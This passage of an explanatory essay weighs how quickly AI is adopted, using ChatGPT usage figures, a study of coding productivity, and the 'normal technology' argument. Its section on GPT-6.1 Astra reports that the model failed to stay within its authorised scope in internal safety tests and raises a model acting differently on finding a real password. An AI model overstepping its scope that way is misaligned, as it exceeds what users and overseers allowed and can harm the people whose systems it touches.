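A language model that writes software avoids most of these delays. It runs in a data centre, where it can be far larger than a car's policy, and the company can start another copy whenever a customer needs one. Its training exercises also resemble its work because both involve real code. If the model makes a mistake, a programmer can usually discard the change.

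People have taken up such systems very quickly. ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, had about 1.2 billion weekly users, or roughly one person in seven worldwide, in September 2026, less than four years after its release. Waymo took longer than that to go from its first public driverless rides to 250,000 rides a week.

Companies have taken up AI more slowly than individuals. In July 2026, 22% of US firms used AI, up from 18% eight months earlier on the same Census question, according to figures discussed by the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis. The figures for individuals and firms aren't directly comparable, and neither shows how heavily AI is used. Someone who asks ChatGPT for one recipe a week counts as a user, and the survey doesn't measure how much of a firm's work AI does.

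A study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang comes closer to measuring results. It found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match, MIT Sloan reported in September 2026.

This is what one would expect if writing code is only part of making software. Suppose it takes 36% of the time needed for a release, while the rest goes on deciding what to build, reviewing it, testing it and talking to customers. If AI makes the coding 2.8 times as fast, the new time is

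0.64 + 0.36 ÷ 2.8 ≈ 0.77

of the old one, so a team can make 30% more releases. Even if the coding took no time at all, it could make only 56% more. To go further, the team would have to speed up the other work too. The 36% is chosen to fit the result, and the real explanation may differ. More code may also mean more unfinished projects, or more lines for the same feature.

Checking also limits the gain in other office work. If an AI system processes 95 invoices out of 100 correctly but doesn't indicate which five are wrong, an accountant still has to look at all of them. A better model might get 99 right without saving her much time. The firm saves more time when it trusts the system enough to stop checking, or has an easy way to find the errors.

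### A model that OpenAI held back

Testing can delay a model's release even when its maker could copy it to every customer in a day. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal safety tests.

The statistics of rare failures are the same for AI models as for driverless cars. To show with 95% confidence that a model oversteps its instructions in fewer than one task in 100,000, testers need about 300,000 tasks without a failure. An AI company can run 300,000 short tasks on many computers at once, so it doesn't have to wait as long as a driverless-car company would for its fleet to accumulate miles.

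But a low failure rate may not be enough for a product with so many users. If each of ChatGPT's weekly users gave such a model one task a week, a failure rate of one in 100,000 would produce 12,000 failures a week. The tests also have to resemble real use, because a model that behaves well in a made-up company's files may behave differently when it finds a real password.

### Invention, application and adoption

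The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a general argument in 2025 for expecting AI to spread slowly. *AI as Normal Technology* distinguishes between the invention of a method, the products people build with it, and the adoption of those products by people and organisations. For example, language models are an invention, and an AI code editor is a product built with them.

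Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship, illustrates the stages with law. Invention is training a better language model, and application is building a legal research tool with it. Adoption is persuading law firms to use the tool throughout their work, which may require new procedures, new rules about who is responsible for errors, and new ways for junior lawyers to learn their trade. The stages move at different speeds, and a faster computer helps mainly with invention.

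Narayanan and Kapoor reply, in a later guide summarised by daily.dev, that the number of ChatGPT users is weaker evidence against this argument than it looks, because instant access to a tool is different from integrating it into work. They also point out that the time Americans spent using AI each day was still a small part of their working time. The study of software releases fits their account well, because programmers adopted the tools quickly but the rest of the process didn't speed up.

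The strongest reply is that the most important adoption could happen inside a single company. As Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* explains, the 2025 scenario *AI 2027* describes superintelligent AI emerging in a research laboratory, in relative isolation. An AI company can use its own models for research without first persuading law firms or road regulators. If those models speed up the next invention, progress could accelerate while most businesses are still deciding which software to buy.

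Later systems might remove many barriers to adoption. Today a firm has to reorganise its work around an AI tool. A system that could join meetings, read old emails and ask a colleague when unsure would need little more preparation than a new employee. It could also do the reviewing and testing that now delay software releases.

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt the first step because they think progress in AI depends on a repeated exchange between research and practical use. For example, Waymo learned how its cars behaved around closed freeway lanes by sending them onto freeways. The case for a laboratory working alone is stronger in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check much of the work. OpenAI's decision about GPT-6.1 Astra suggests that even in these fields, safety may be harder to establish than skill.

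The reply is weakest where strangers bear the risk. A much more capable AI might find the fault in Waymo's software in an afternoon and simulate a million lane closures by evening, but California regulators would still want evidence that the repaired cars stop for real cones before letting them drive past road workers again.
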